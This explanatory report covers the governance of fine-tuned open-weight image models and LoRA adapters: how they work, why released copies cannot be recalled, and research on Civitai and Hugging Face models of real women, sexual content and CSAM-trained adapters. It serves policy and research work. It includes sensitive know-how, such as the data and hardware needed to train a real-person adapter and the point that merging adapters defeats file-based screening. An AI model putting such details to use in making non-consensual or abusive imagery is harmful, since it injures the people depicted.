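# Governing fine-tuned open-weight image models after release

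## Open-weight image models and the adapters people make for them

An open-weight image model turns a written description into a picture, and anyone can download its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. With these weights and some free software, a person can run the model on a home computer. Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, brought such models to a mass audience. Its users soon began fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of pictures they chose, and posted the results online for others.

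Most of what people post for open-weight image models is adapters, small files of changes that a user adds to a large general model, or base model. The typical adapter teaches the model a drawing style or a cartoon character. Some adapters reproduce the likeness of a real person who never agreed to it, and some are used to make sexual images of children. Proposals for dealing with these files target the base model, the adapter, the web page that advertises it, or the resulting image. A rule that works well for one of these may not affect the others.

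### How the picture gets made

Nearly all current open models use diffusion or a closely related method, flow matching. Both start from random noise and turn it into a picture in steps.

During training, a program adds a known amount of random noise to a captioned picture and has a neural network estimate the noise. After a vast number of examples, the network can separate picture from noise at any noise level. To generate a picture, the program starts with pure noise and a written prompt. The network estimates the noise, the program removes some of it, and these two steps repeat until a picture remains.

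Doing this on every pixel is slow. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, noted that the strongest pixel-based models often needed hundreds of days of computing on a single graphics processor. Their remedy, which became the basis of Stable Diffusion, was to shrink the picture first. One network, the encoder, compresses each image into a smaller grid of numbers; if it shrinks each side eightfold, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. All the noising and denoising happens on that grid, and a decoder turns the finished grid back into pixels in one pass. The quantity that training makes as small as possible is the average of

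‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

where ε is the noise that the program really added and ε_θ is the network's estimate of it. The network bases that estimate on the noisy grid z_t, the step number t and the prompt y, which a text encoder τ has turned into numbers.

The prompt guides the image through layers called cross-attention. In these layers, the network multiplies its working version of the image by one matrix of weights and the encoded text by two others, then uses the products to calculate how much each word should affect each part of the image. These matrices hold much of what the model has learned about how to depict what words describe, and they are among the weights that adapters adjust.

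### Local use, hosted generation and the current base models

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) made the usual distinction between closed models, which people can reach only through the developer's website or programming interface, and open models, which they can run and modify without the developer's oversight. A provider that hosts a model receives every prompt and produces every image, so it can refuse a request, check an output or close an account, but there is no such provider when someone runs a model on a private computer.

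Companies can also host open-weight models on their own servers. Black Forest Labs, the German company behind the FLUX models, gives away the weights of its open models and sells access to hosted versions. In *Post-training image models for fandom* (2026), the chatbot company Character.AI described how it trained Alibaba's open Qwen-Image further and served the result in its own app. Character.AI can monitor and filter what people generate in the app, but someone who downloads Qwen-Image directly has no such company overseeing their use, even though both models come from the same weights.

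Open weights usually carry a licence, and its terms can change between versions. The first Qwen-Image came with the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Its successor came with a different one, as the French technology site Developpez reported in *Alibaba Cloud lance Qwen-Image-2.1, un modèle IA de génération d'images*. A licence gives the developer grounds to complain or sue if someone breaks its terms, but it does not stop the software from running.

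The leading base models have changed several times since 2022. The first wave of fine-tuning used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor, SDXL. Black Forest Labs, whose team had worked on Stable Diffusion, launched in August 2024 with FLUX.1, according to movetheneedle.news' *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026). Qwen-Image followed in August 2025 with 20 billion parameters. Willison (2025), in *Qwen-Image*, put the download at 53.97 GB, which was large for a home computer.

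Since then the models have shrunk. The image-generating part of Qwen-Image-2.1, released in September 2026, has 7 billion parameters, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing* (2026). Martindale's *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* (2026) reported that the model can make a picture in under 30 seconds on an RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020. In October, Black Forest Labs released an even smaller model, with 5.6 billion parameters and a main file of 11.2 GB. The company's *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) ranks it first among the open models in its comparison, ahead of the 12.9-billion-parameter Krea 2. A compressed version runs on cards with 8 GB of video memory and makes a picture in under nine seconds on a mid-range card. The release includes a version meant for fine-tuning, and software for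 training adapters supported it on the first day.

Qwen-Image-2.1 and FLUX 3 Image Klein, two of the newest models, also accept up to ten reference images as input. The base model can therefore do some tasks that people used to train an adapter for, such as keeping a character recognisable from scene to scene. Rules that apply only to adapter files will not cover images made this way.

People keep using old base models after new ones are released. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, surveyed 63,288 adapters on one large hosting site. Of those that named a base model, 68.7% were for FLUX models, 18.5% for SDXL and its offshoots, and only 1.5% for Qwen-Image. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) found a different mix when it searched eight hosting sites for models that openly advertise content the sites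 prohibit or restrict. Of the 22,135 it found that named a base, 4,812, or more than a fifth, were for Stable Diffusion 1.x or 2.x, the oldest generation, which dates from 2022. The two studies sampled different sets of sites, which may explain part of the difference. Decisions about the next release cannot affect models built on that older generation.

### Checkpoints, merges and adapters

A checkpoint is a complete set of weights that can generate images without any other model file. Fine-tuning all of a model's weights produces a new checkpoint as large as the original, so an 11.2 GB base model yields another 11.2 GB file.

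A merged model is also a checkpoint. Its maker blends the weights of existing models, or permanently adds the weights of adapters to a base model, and may do no training.

An adapter contains only changes to a base model's weights, so it produces nothing without that model. It generally will not fit a different family of models because their matrices have different shapes.

Adapters far outnumber checkpoints. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) collected data on everything published up to January 2025 on Civitai, the best-known hosting site for image models. They counted 221,304 adapters and 9,948 checkpoints, a ratio of about 22 to 1. (Their adapters include textual inversions, even smaller files that teach a model a new "word" without changing its weights.) The harmful group that Wang and colleagues assembled had 22,806 adapters and 1,141 checkpoints,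 or about 20 to 1. Makers disclosed that only 211 of the models came from merging, but disclosure is voluntary, so the true figure is probably higher.

A derivative can also come to be treated as a base model without the original developer having any say. Some checkpoints that hobbyists fine-tuned from SDXL became so popular that hosting sites now list them as base models, and people train adapters for them.

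### The arithmetic of LoRA

In this field, "adapter" nearly always means a LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft devised the method for language models (*LoRA*, 2021), because storing a full copy of the model for every new task had become very expensive. People working with image models adopted it later.

A neural network consists largely of matrices, which are rectangular tables of weights. Call one of them W, with d rows and k columns. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every number in W. LoRA freezes W and learns two thin matrices instead: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so the software can simply add it on:

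W′ = W + BA

The file people share contains B and A but not W. The saving depends on keeping the rank, r, small. B starts at zero, so an untrained adapter has no effect. Training changes A and B but leaves W fixed.

Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a trained model to a new task needs only a few independent directions of change, and their experiments supported this. On GPT-3, a rank of one or two sufficed for matrices whose full rank was 12,288. Each direction works roughly like a rule for pushing the output a certain way when a certain pattern appears in the input. A few such rules per matrix can do much to teach a model one face or one brushstroke, because the base model can already draw faces and brushstrokes in general.

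Take a matrix of 3,072 by 3,072, a realistic size for a large image model, and a rank of 16:

- W holds 3,072 × 3,072 = 9,437,184 numbers.
- B holds 3,072 × 16 = 49,152 numbers, and A holds 16 × 3,072 = 49,152.
- Together, B and A hold 98,304 numbers, about 1% of W.

At two bytes per number, the rank-16 adapter takes 0.2 MB, compared with 18.9 MB for the full matrix. For a d-by-d matrix, an adapter of rank r is 2r/d the size of the original, so doubling the rank doubles the file size. Rank 16 is also the most common choice in practice. Africa and colleagues found it in 47.4% of the adapters whose rank they could read.

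If every weight in an 11.2 GB model were in a matrix of this shape, and every matrix received an update, the adapter would be about 117 MB. Many adapters are much smaller because their makers use a lower rank or update only some of the matrices. Africa and colleagues describe the usual size as a few megabytes, about the size of a phone photo.

Adapters take up far less storage than full copies of a model, which makes customised models easier to share. Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred customised copies of GPT-3 would take up 35 terabytes as full models, but only 354 GB as one shared model with a hundred adapters. Hobbyists can likewise keep one base image model and many adapters on a hard drive, and use software to swap the adapters in and out. People who post an adapter don't have to host the base model, because someone else, usually its developer, already does.

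Anyone can compute W + BA once and save the result as an ordinary checkpoint. The merged model produces the same pictures, but there is no longer a separate adapter file, so a check that relies on reading B and A won't work.

### What people make with them

Most uses are unremarkable. Illustrators want a consistent style, comic authors want the same hero on every page, and a shop may want its own product in each advertisement. Of the models in Wagner and Cetinic's collection, 50% carried the tag "character" and 32% the tag "anime". The thirty most downloaded adapters included tools for sharpening detail, for line drawing and for imitating Chinese ink painting, as well as several that were plainly pornographic. Character.AI wanted its model to keep a character consistent across styles from ink wash to pixel art. Base models have also long been used in ordinary commercial work. According to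 a Black Forest Labs figure cited by movetheneedle.news, FLUX has generated more than 51 million images on the design platform Envato, about a quarter of all the images generated there.

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) are the two kinds of harm that dominate the debate. NCII means sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent, including both leaked photographs and synthetic images. AI-generated CSAM is CSAM that someone produced or altered with an AI model. Africa and colleagues, drawing on British government and charity definitions, count AI-generated images as CSAM alongside photographs, videos and livestreams.

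The number of harmful models in each category does not explain which categories get the most attention. Of the 23,947 models that Wang and colleagues classed as harmful, 9,065 advertised infringements of intellectual property, usually other people's cartoon characters. Only 935 advertised the likeness of a real person, and 1,105 advertised minors in sexual contexts. The count for real people would surely have been higher before Civitai banned such models in 2025. Most of the sexual models did not depict a specific person.

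These two categories differ from the rest in whom they harm. An unlicensed cartoon character costs a company money, whereas a woman named in a sexual image can lose her job or be put in danger, and Wagner and Cetinic cite cases that ended in suicide or murder. Of the 2,083 real-person models that Hawkins and colleagues labelled by hand, 96% depicted women. They also cite a survey in which 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake (a realistic synthetic image of a real person) that showed someone associated with their school. CSAM is also harder to test for, because producing a test image may itself be a crime, so a hosting site cannot simply run a suspect file to see what it does.

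However, a real-person adapter is a tool, not NCII itself, and the same file can produce a passport photo. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the danger to a combination of abilities, since a model that can render a particular person and can also render sexual content can render both at once. An uploader can therefore say that the adapter was only meant for portraits. Sometimes that will be true, and some people train adapters of themselves.

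Hawkins and colleagues report that making an adapter for a real person can require as few as 20 images, 24 GB of video memory and about 15 minutes. They did not test this themselves, partly for ethical reasons, and took the figures from model descriptions, a guide on Civitai and video tutorials, whose creators have reason to make the job sound easy. Some of the most popular adapters used around 200 images. At the time, 24 GB was the memory of an expensive gaming card and far more than an ordinary laptop had. Even if the real effort is several times greater, one person with a hobbyist's computer can still do it, and many people have more than 20 photographs on a public social media account. Base models have become smaller since those figures appeared, and Black Forest Labs presents lower adaptation costs as a selling point of its latest one.

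### Model cards, tags and trigger words

A shared adapter usually comes with a model card, a page or document describing it. The card gives a title, the base model the adapter needs, a free-text description and often some sample pictures. The site's search engine sorts files by tags, which are short labels such as "style", "character" or "woman". The uploader writes nearly all of this. Wang and colleagues selected harmful models by what the cards advertised, so their counts leave out models whose uploaders didn't mention a harmful use.

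Many cards also list trigger words. During fine-tuning, the maker pairs the training pictures with captions that contain a chosen word or phrase, and the model learns to associate it with the new subject. Including the trigger in a later prompt makes the model generate that subject. Makers disclosed at least one trigger for 77% of the models in the harmful group. Many triggers bear little relation to what the adapter does, and some makers choose a meaningless string because the base model doesn't already associate it with any image.

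In tests by Wang and colleagues, most of the average increase in harmfulness came from loading the adapter, not from using its trigger. They ran 170 of the harmful models on a standard set of harmful prompts and had another AI model score the pictures for harmfulness from 1 to 5. On prompts in their own speciality, the models averaged 3.42 without the trigger and 3.49 with it, compared with 3.07 for the unmodified base models. A particular adapter may depend on its trigger far more.

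Training software automatically writes some information into the adapter file itself, and the amount depends on the software. In a survey by Africa and colleagues, 21% of adapters carried a detailed record of their training, including how often each word appeared in the captions. Another 45% recorded little more than the base model, a step count and one trigger word. None of these fields records whether the person pictured gave permission, and Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of consent in any of the model cards they reviewed for models of real people.

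## Why a released adapter cannot be recalled

The uploader or the hosting site can delete an adapter that depicts a woman without her consent, but neither can delete the copies that other people have already downloaded. Persistence means that a released file still exists and can still be used after its author or host withdraws it. For an adapter, this requires someone to have a copy, the right base model, and software that can load the two together.

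An adapter persists as long as a copy exists, even if it is on one person's hard drive and nobody else can get it. Persistence is distinct from availability, which is how easily someone who wants the file can find and obtain it, and from reproducibility, which is how easily someone could make an equivalent file if every copy disappeared. Someone who kept the training pictures, for example, may be able to replace a lost adapter in an evening. Most measurements in this field concern availability, because researchers can count the withdrawn files that anyone can still download but cannot count private copies.

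### Images, apps and ordinary software

People can make perfect copies of an adapter or an abusive image, and nobody can recall the copies. Copies of an image only bring the same scene to more viewers, whereas someone with an adapter of a real person can keep making new scenes of her, including scenes that the adapter's maker never thought of. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) argued that AI models are hard to moderate because they are tools with open-ended uses and can also contain content memorised from their training data.

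A hosted "nudify" app, which turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, can do similar harm but is much easier to switch off than a released adapter. The model stays on the operator's servers, so every customer loses the service when the servers stop. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) studied discussions on 4chan and Reddit between June and November 2025. In one Reddit thread, customers had suddenly lost access to an app, and one complained about unused credits. Mentions of another app fell sharply when its operator gave itself the right to cancel users' rewards. Apple and Google also removed dozens of nudify apps from their stores after press coverage, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). Apps do return after takedowns, but only if an operator brings them back, whereas an adapter that someone has already downloaded keeps working throughout.

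Like an adapter, ordinary software sits on the user's computer. Users can often refuse an update, but most accept them because they want the fixes. Many programs also check a licence online or depend on a company's server, so the company can disable them. An adapter has no such link to its maker. Someone who downloaded it to make sexual images of a celebrity has no reason to replace it with a version that can't make them.

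### The argument and its premises

The argument that control after release is weak has four premises:

1. Copies of an adapter are perfect and nearly free.
2. A copy can run without its author or host seeing it.
3. No channel exists to patch or revoke copies.
4. One file can produce an unlimited number of images, and users can combine it with other files.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) had already made part of this case for open-weight models in general. It lists the developer's inability to withdraw access and the difficulty of monitoring use among the distinctive properties of these models.

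Users have downloaded many copies of released adapters. Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, with 14.9 million downloads in total, or about 430 each on average. Some people will have downloaded a file twice or deleted it later, but a model persists as long as one copy survives. Download counts vary widely, though, and an adapter with only three downloads may well disappear when its page does.

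Withdrawn files remain in circulation. For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) followed a 4chan board for 41 days in early 2026 and collected links to the fine-tuned models that its users shared. Nearly all the openly sexual models came through a single archive. Of the models shared there, 63.0% had disappeared from their original site at least once but were still downloadable. Wang and colleagues found that 997 of the 8,318 harmful models (12%) in their own sample from an archive were still accessible after their original site had banned them.

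Neither figure measures the share of all removed adapters that people can still download, and nobody has published that number. Cui and colleagues counted only links that still worked, and Wang and colleagues started with what the archive listed, so a file that had vanished completely would appear in neither study.

The public copies are also fairly concentrated. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the archived files to 424 accounts on another hosting site, which could remove many copies by acting against those accounts. It would also need to find all the duplicates, because two of the collections contained the same 9,982 files, and even a thorough clean-up would leave private copies in place.

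Outsiders cannot see when someone uses a model on a private computer, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that a company that hosts models for others knows which ones are in use. Wang and colleagues found two such companies offering 3,930 of the models the study classed as harmful. The companies could stop running these models, although neither discloses how much people use them.

An image that leaves a private computer may contain some clues to its origin. Cui and colleagues used a commercial detector to estimate which family of models had produced each image, but this does not identify the adapter or the person who ran it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that developers of open-weight models cannot trace particular cases of misuse to a source.

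The lack of a recall channel is the hardest premise to fault. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there is no way to roll back every copy of a model once its weights are public. The host of a closed model can fix it for everyone, but the developer of an open model cannot be sure that users will adopt a fix. The makers of image-generation software could add a list of banned files, but they could not make everyone install that version.

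The premise that a released adapter cannot be recalled applies only to copies people already have, and a host can still refuse new download requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do, including limiting use, investigating abuse and discontinuing a model, and concludes that a download ends each of these powers "with respect to that copy".

People can keep making images with an adapter for as long as they have a computer that runs it. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) studied the "bounties" that Civitai users offered for custom work and found that most were for adapters, which buyers could reuse and share.

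Combination follows from the arithmetic of LoRA, since a second adapter just adds another term:

W′ = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

Combining two adapters may give poor results, since one set of changes can interfere with the other. When the combination works, though, the model can do things that neither adapter would enable alone. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Evaluation without Generation* that an adapter's capabilities depend on what it is combined with. A hosting site can examine the file it receives but cannot know what else a user will load with it.

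The premises show that authors and hosts have little control over existing copies, but not that nothing works after release. They also do not show how many people will use those copies, or how much harm the copies add to what those people could have done without them. Kapoor and colleagues call this added harm marginal risk, measured against what closed models and older technology already make possible. The main objections to the persistence argument are about the size of this risk.

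### Would a perfect recall help?

If retraining an adapter takes minutes, someone could post a new one the same afternoon, even if a site could delete every existing copy at once. On this view, the lasting problem is the base model and the knowledge of how to fine-tune it. The base model is also an open file that nobody can recall.

Some evidence suggests that know-how matters. Medeiros and colleagues identified 71 named 4chan users who began posting generated content after taking part in other ways. Before that, 40 of them had interacted with what the researchers call "educators", people who share tools or teach others to use them. Educators wrote only 1.3% of the posts. However, over 95% of posts were anonymous, so the 71 may be unusual. People who were about to start making images may also have been more likely to seek out an educator.

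Know-how can also be lost. Many of the guides the researchers examined had gone offline by the time they submitted their paper. One user who asked where to find a missing guide got it only because someone else had saved a copy. Written instructions, like adapters, can therefore persist through saved copies, though a person who has learned the method no longer needs them.

Skilled users can easily replace a removed adapter, but the objection overstates how easily everyone else can. After Civitai banned models of real people, one forum user wrote that people had made new private adapters of celebrities, but that adapters of two particular women were nowhere to be found. Someone who could easily train an adapter would have had little reason to look for one. That is a single comment, but by the researchers' automated count, only 62 of 17,702 requests for generated images on the same forum received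 a reply with an image or resource. The count may have missed some replies, and some people whose requests went unmet may have turned to a nudify app. Even so, it suggests that not everyone who wants such an image can make one.

Making an adapter harder to find can matter even when copies are certain to persist. Many people use what they can find quickly, so a file that takes an invitation or an evening of searching to get will probably have fewer users than one on the first page of search results. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* describes how search engines lead people directly to tools for making non-consensual images, so reducing availability depends on search companies as well as hosting sites.

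*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) provides the best evidence against relying on site closures. After MrDeepfakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, closed in May 2025, activity grew elsewhere. All three sites in the study recorded more posts and contributors in one year than MrDeepfakes had in seven. In five of seven comparisons, sections devoted to sexual deepfakes grew faster than other sections of the same site. Committed users clearly found somewhere else to go. But counts of posts and contributors are weak evidence about casual users who gave up, and demand might have grown even faster if MrDeepfakes had stayed open.

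A decline in casual use would also protect some people more than others. It could greatly reduce the number of fake images of a film star, whom thousands of strangers might otherwise target, but it would do much less for a woman whose former partner is determined to make such images.

People keep using old base models after newer ones appear, which limits how much value an adapter loses with age. SDXL, which dates from 2023, was still the most common base among the models in Cui and colleagues' 2026 collection, at 35.9%, ahead of FLUX at 29.5%. Someone who likes the old results can keep copies of both the base model and the adapter. Companies can retire a closed model for everyone, which Kapoor and colleagues criticise because it prevents scientists from repeating earlier work. Open weights let scientists keep the model they need, but also let people keep using abusive adapters.

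### Four hard cases

Ease of copying is the main obstacle to recalling an adapter that depicts a celebrity. Many strangers want the file, so somebody is likely to keep it and post it again. Cui and colleagues found 864 openly sexual adapters of specific people, almost all of them famous women. The adapters depicted 492 women in total, so at least some women were the subject of more than one, and removing one file may leave a close substitute online. Since photographs of celebrities are plentiful, a skilled user could also train a replacement. Even deleting every copy of an adapter would therefore help mainly by making such adapters harder to find for people who cannot make their own.

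Copying matters much less when an adapter depicts a private person, because few strangers want the file. The main difficulty is that the maker can use it without anyone else knowing. One 4chan user claimed to have made adapters of every girl they knew, and if those files never left the user's computer, no hosting site had a chance to remove them. If the maker does upload an adapter, fast removal may work unusually well because the only other copy may be the maker's own. Someone would still have to reach the maker to deal with that copy.

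Yet adapters may be a fairly small part of the danger to private people. Cui and colleagues classified 55.8% of the sexual fakes on the board as depicting non-celebrities, using an automated method that was 88% accurate on a test set. SDXL accounted for 36.4% of the fully generated images of celebrities but only 18.2% of those of other people. They attribute this difference to the many ready-made adapters of celebrities. Deleting adapters would not stop a user from targeting someone who has none, because some editing tools need only a single photograph.

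The inability to revoke copies does the most damage when an adapter was trained on child sexual abuse images. Remaking such an adapter requires these images, and obtaining them is a serious crime, so if every copy disappeared, many would-be users could not easily replace it. The objection that a deleted adapter can quickly be retrained is therefore weak in this case, except for offenders who already have a collection. Suriyakumar and colleagues report that offenders fine-tune models to depict particular children, including survivors of earlier abuse, and that the small files are easy to exchange.

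The adapter may also have memorised some of the abuse images it was trained on. Gorwa and Veale argue that if people can easily retrieve memorised material from a model, hosting the model amounts to hosting that material. By that reasoning, an adapter that had memorised an abuse image would be another copy of that image as well as a tool for making new ones.

Illustrators and advertisers might use a style adapter that makes pictures look more like ordinary photographs. Nothing in it depicts a real person, but if someone loads it with an adapter trained on a neighbour's likeness and a base model that can produce nudity, the resulting fake is more convincing. The danger comes entirely from the combination. This isn't persistence in the strict sense, because nobody has withdrawn the style adapter or had a good reason to. Recalling it would also take it away from all its legitimate users.

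Inspecting an adapter's file would not reveal everything it can be used to produce. The screening method of Suriyakumar and colleagues checks whether someone trained an adapter directly on prohibited material, but it does not cover combinations of adapters or merged models. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) notes that fine-tuning often changes related content as well as the intended subject, so an adapter's effects can be broader than its label. A style can also remain available after its adapter file is gone if someone has merged the adapter into a checkpoint. Wang and colleagues found 63 harmful models whose makers said they had done this.

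## How adapters are shared on community hosting sites

On a hosting site built for image models, strangers browsing for something new can find an adapter, and many of them can try it there without downloading it. An uploader could instead put the adapter on any storage service and post a link, but only people who saw the link would find it.

Civitai is the largest community hosting site for adapters. It opened in 2022, and by November 2024 it had about 3 million registered users and at least 12 million visitors a month, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*. The most detailed studies of the site use data from before May 2025, when Civitai banned models of real people.

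### What a site adds to a file

Much of the advertising for adapters comes from images made with them. An image on Civitai can include a record of the settings, base model and adapters that produced it, so a visitor who likes the image can go straight to the adapter. According to Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's weekly announcements, Civitai changed its image search in November 2026 to match what a picture shows instead of the words of its prompt.

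Civitai doesn't disclose how tags affect what visitors see, but Wagner and Cetinic think popular tags probably make a file easier to find, which would encourage other makers to use the same tags. They found the tag "female" even on adapters meant only to change a picture's style. Almost 21% of the models tagged "woman" also had the tag "sexy", compared with 1.3% of adapters tagged "man".

The site ranks creators as well as models, and before the ban it had a leaderboard for makers of celebrity models. Users can also tip creators in Buzz, a site currency that they can spend on things like generating images and that cost a dollar per thousand at the time of the studies. Hawkins and colleagues counted almost 1.5 million Buzz, or roughly $1,500, in tips to all the models tagged "Celebrity". That is about four cents per model, so tips can't have been the main motive for most makers. It seems more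 likely that they wanted a place on the leaderboard or wanted the adapter for themselves.

Civitai also runs a generator on its own servers, so a visitor can use an adapter from a phone. Since September 2026, paying members have been able to load any checkpoint in a standard file format, provided the generator already runs its base model. Users can also train an adapter on the site by uploading pictures and choosing a base model, then publish it from the same account. They don't need an expensive graphics card, a requirement that once kept some people from making adapters.

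Because Civitai hosts training and generation, it can examine what goes into these adapters and what people later make with them, information it wouldn't have about a finished file from someone's home computer. Its training tool shows a maturity rating for each picture in the training set, and charges non-members in a different kind of Buzz, the site's virtual currency, when some of the pictures are mature.

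### Civitai and Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a general AI repository that hosts models, datasets and small web apps called Spaces, and offers services for running models remotely. Hawkins and colleagues put its collection at more than 1.2 million models, of which just over 50,000 turned text into images. Many people go there for base models. At the time of the study, two versions of Stable Diffusion together had 5 million downloads a month. On its Hugging Face profile, Civitai describes its aim as making it easy to "share and rate custom models".

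To compare the two sites, Hawkins and colleagues searched for models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names and removed those with few downloads. They labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand, identifying models of real people from their names and descriptions, and openly sexual models from their names alone.

| Site and model family | Models examined | Real people | Openly sexual |
|---|---|---|---|
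| Civitai, Stable Diffusion | 7,119 | 799 (11%) | 233 (3.3%) |
| Civitai, FLUX | 3,072 | 1,085 (35%) | 164 (5.3%) |
| Hugging Face, Stable Diffusion | 3,872 | 11 (0.3%) | 178 (4.6%) |
| Hugging Face, FLUX | 1,286 | 186 (14.5%) | 44 (3.4%) |

Openly sexual models made up a similar, small share of both collections, while models of real people were far more common on Civitai. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the Civitai sample included only adapters and the download thresholds differed between the two sites. However, these differences seem unlikely to explain a gap as large as 799 to 11.

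One likely reason for the gap is that Civitai made such models easy to browse. Visitors could click a "Celebrity" tag to see a list of them, whereas on Hugging Face they would more often have had to search for a particular name. Civitai's visitors also came for pictures, while many Hugging Face users work on language or speech.

Hugging Face was still a notable source. Its FLUX models of real people were getting 75,632 downloads a month, and openly sexual models made up 3.4% of the files in its FLUX sample but received 12.6% of the downloads.

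### Models of real people before the ban

Hawkins and colleagues used Civitai's API to collect the public record of every model tagged "Celebrity". Of the 34,439 models, 80% were also tagged "LoRA". The first appeared in November 2022, the month the site launched. In December 2024 alone, users uploaded almost 2,400.

Uploads jumped in August 2024, when FLUX.1 came out. In the hand-labelled sample, real people were the subject of 44.3% of the FLUX adapters uploaded that December. The sample left out adapters with fewer than 250 downloads, and those uploaded in December had little time to reach that number. The 44.3% is therefore probably a better estimate for adapters that gained downloads quickly than for all uploads that month.

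Wagner and Cetinic counted real-person adapters in a different way and got almost the same total. They counted adapters with a "person of interest" flag in Civitai's records and found 33,804, or 15.27% of all adapters on the site in January 2025. 404 Media, a technology news site, has since reported more than 50,000 models. Uploads in the months before the ban may explain part of the difference.

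A small number of accounts supplied most of these files. Hawkins and colleagues found 2,804 uploaders of "Celebrity" models. Almost half of them, 1,397 accounts, had posted one model each, or about 4% of the models, while the other 1,407 averaged more than 23 each. The most active account had posted 975. A site that wanted to slow the supply could have made a good start by dealing with the most active accounts, though a banned user can open a new one.

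Most of the popular models depicted famous women. Of the hundred most downloaded, 97 depicted individual women, one depicted a man and two depicted groups. Film and television performers accounted for 46 of the hundred, musicians for 25, adult performers for 14 and internet personalities for 13. The hand-labelled models showed the same imbalance, and those depicting women received 98.4% of the Civitai downloads.

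Some of the people tagged "Celebrity" were not widely known. More than 1,100 of the models had a tag for Instagram, 504 for YouTube, 317 for Twitch and 287 for TikTok, and at least one person with an Instagram tag had fewer than 10,000 followers there. Someone with so few followers has plenty of photographs online but probably no agent or lawyer to look for misuse of them.

Wagner and Cetinic tried to count the different people the adapters depicted. They extracted names from the file titles and used three language models to identify each person, keeping a result only if at least two models gave the same name and country and all three gave the same gender. This left 8,243 individuals. Actors were the most common group among both sexes, followed by adult performers among the women and public figures among the men. The method can only recognise people with a public record, so it would miss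 a private person even if her full name was in the title.

Neither study can show how many of these adapters people used to make sexual images. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and judged each maker's intent from tags and descriptions. Of the "Celebrity" models, 14.5% were tagged "sexy", but only 77 models were tagged "nude" and 46 "nsfw" (not safe for work). Civitai did not allow sexual images of real people on its pages, so makers had good reason to avoid the more explicit tags. But some of the models tagged "sexy" may never have produced a nude.

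Download counts have similar limits. They don't show how many people used a file or whether anyone made more than a few pictures with it, and they exclude adapters kept private or traded in closed groups. The "Celebrity" tag is also accurate only if uploaders label their work correctly. These records are good evidence of how openly Civitai offered likenesses of real women and how many visitors downloaded them, but weak evidence of how much abuse followed.

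### Sexual content across the site

For their 2026 study in *Big Data & Society*, Wagner and Cetinic also collected the records of 40,630,560 images shared on Civitai in 2023 and 2024. The share that counted as NSFW rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024.

Civitai rates pictures PG, PG-13, R, X or XXX. Wagner and Cetinic analysed a sample of pictures of people and counted everything above PG as NSFW. PG-13 covers revealing clothing and light gore, so their count includes many pictures that most people wouldn't call pornographic. Automated classifiers and human reviewers assign the ratings, and Wagner and Cetinic note that such classifiers are more likely to mislabel pictures of women as explicit.

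The sample had 29,073 recognisable human figures, with more than six women for every man. Age-estimation software gave an average age of 23.7 for the women and 31.2 for the men. Such software is unreliable on stylised faces, and many of the pictures mixed cartoon and photographic features. Even so, only very large errors would produce such a lopsided count of women and men.

The study attributes the rise in sexual content to a feedback loop. Sexual pictures attract attention, which brings tips in Buzz and a higher ranking, and other makers then copy what did well. The trend fits this explanation, and the site's rankings and tips could work this way. But the share of sexual content would also have risen if users came to Civitai because other services had refused their requests, or if better models made sexual images more convincing. The study wasn't designed to separate these causes.

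Popular checkpoints may add to the trend. Wagner and Cetinic gave the ten most downloaded ones the prompts "woman" and "man", with identical settings. The women in the images were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. Most of the ten are derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5 or SDXL, which showed a milder version of the same bias. The test was small, with only one random seed, but someone who loads an adapter of a real woman into one of these checkpoints may get a nude image without asking for one.

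Automatic captioning can have a similar effect during training. Many makers let software caption their training pictures. Wagner and Cetinic could identify the captioning system for about 11,000 of the 40,000 most downloaded models. In more than 70% of these, the captions matched the vocabulary of an anime image board with many sexual labels. That vocabulary also appeared in 42.6% of the models of real people. Among all the models with readable captions, about half had at least one sexual term, and 5.6% had terms that usually refer to sexualised depictions of minors. Hosting sites can check the captions when the training software has kept them in the file, but captions don't prove what the pictures showed, since the software can mislabel them.

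### Paid requests

Civitai's bounties let a user pay someone else to make an adapter. The requester posts a title, a description, example pictures and a prize in Buzz. Other users submit entries, and the requester picks one or more winners. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, a study by researchers at Indiana University and Stanford, covers the 4,847 public bounties posted between 15 October 2023 and 30 January 2025. Requesters had awarded 84% of them.

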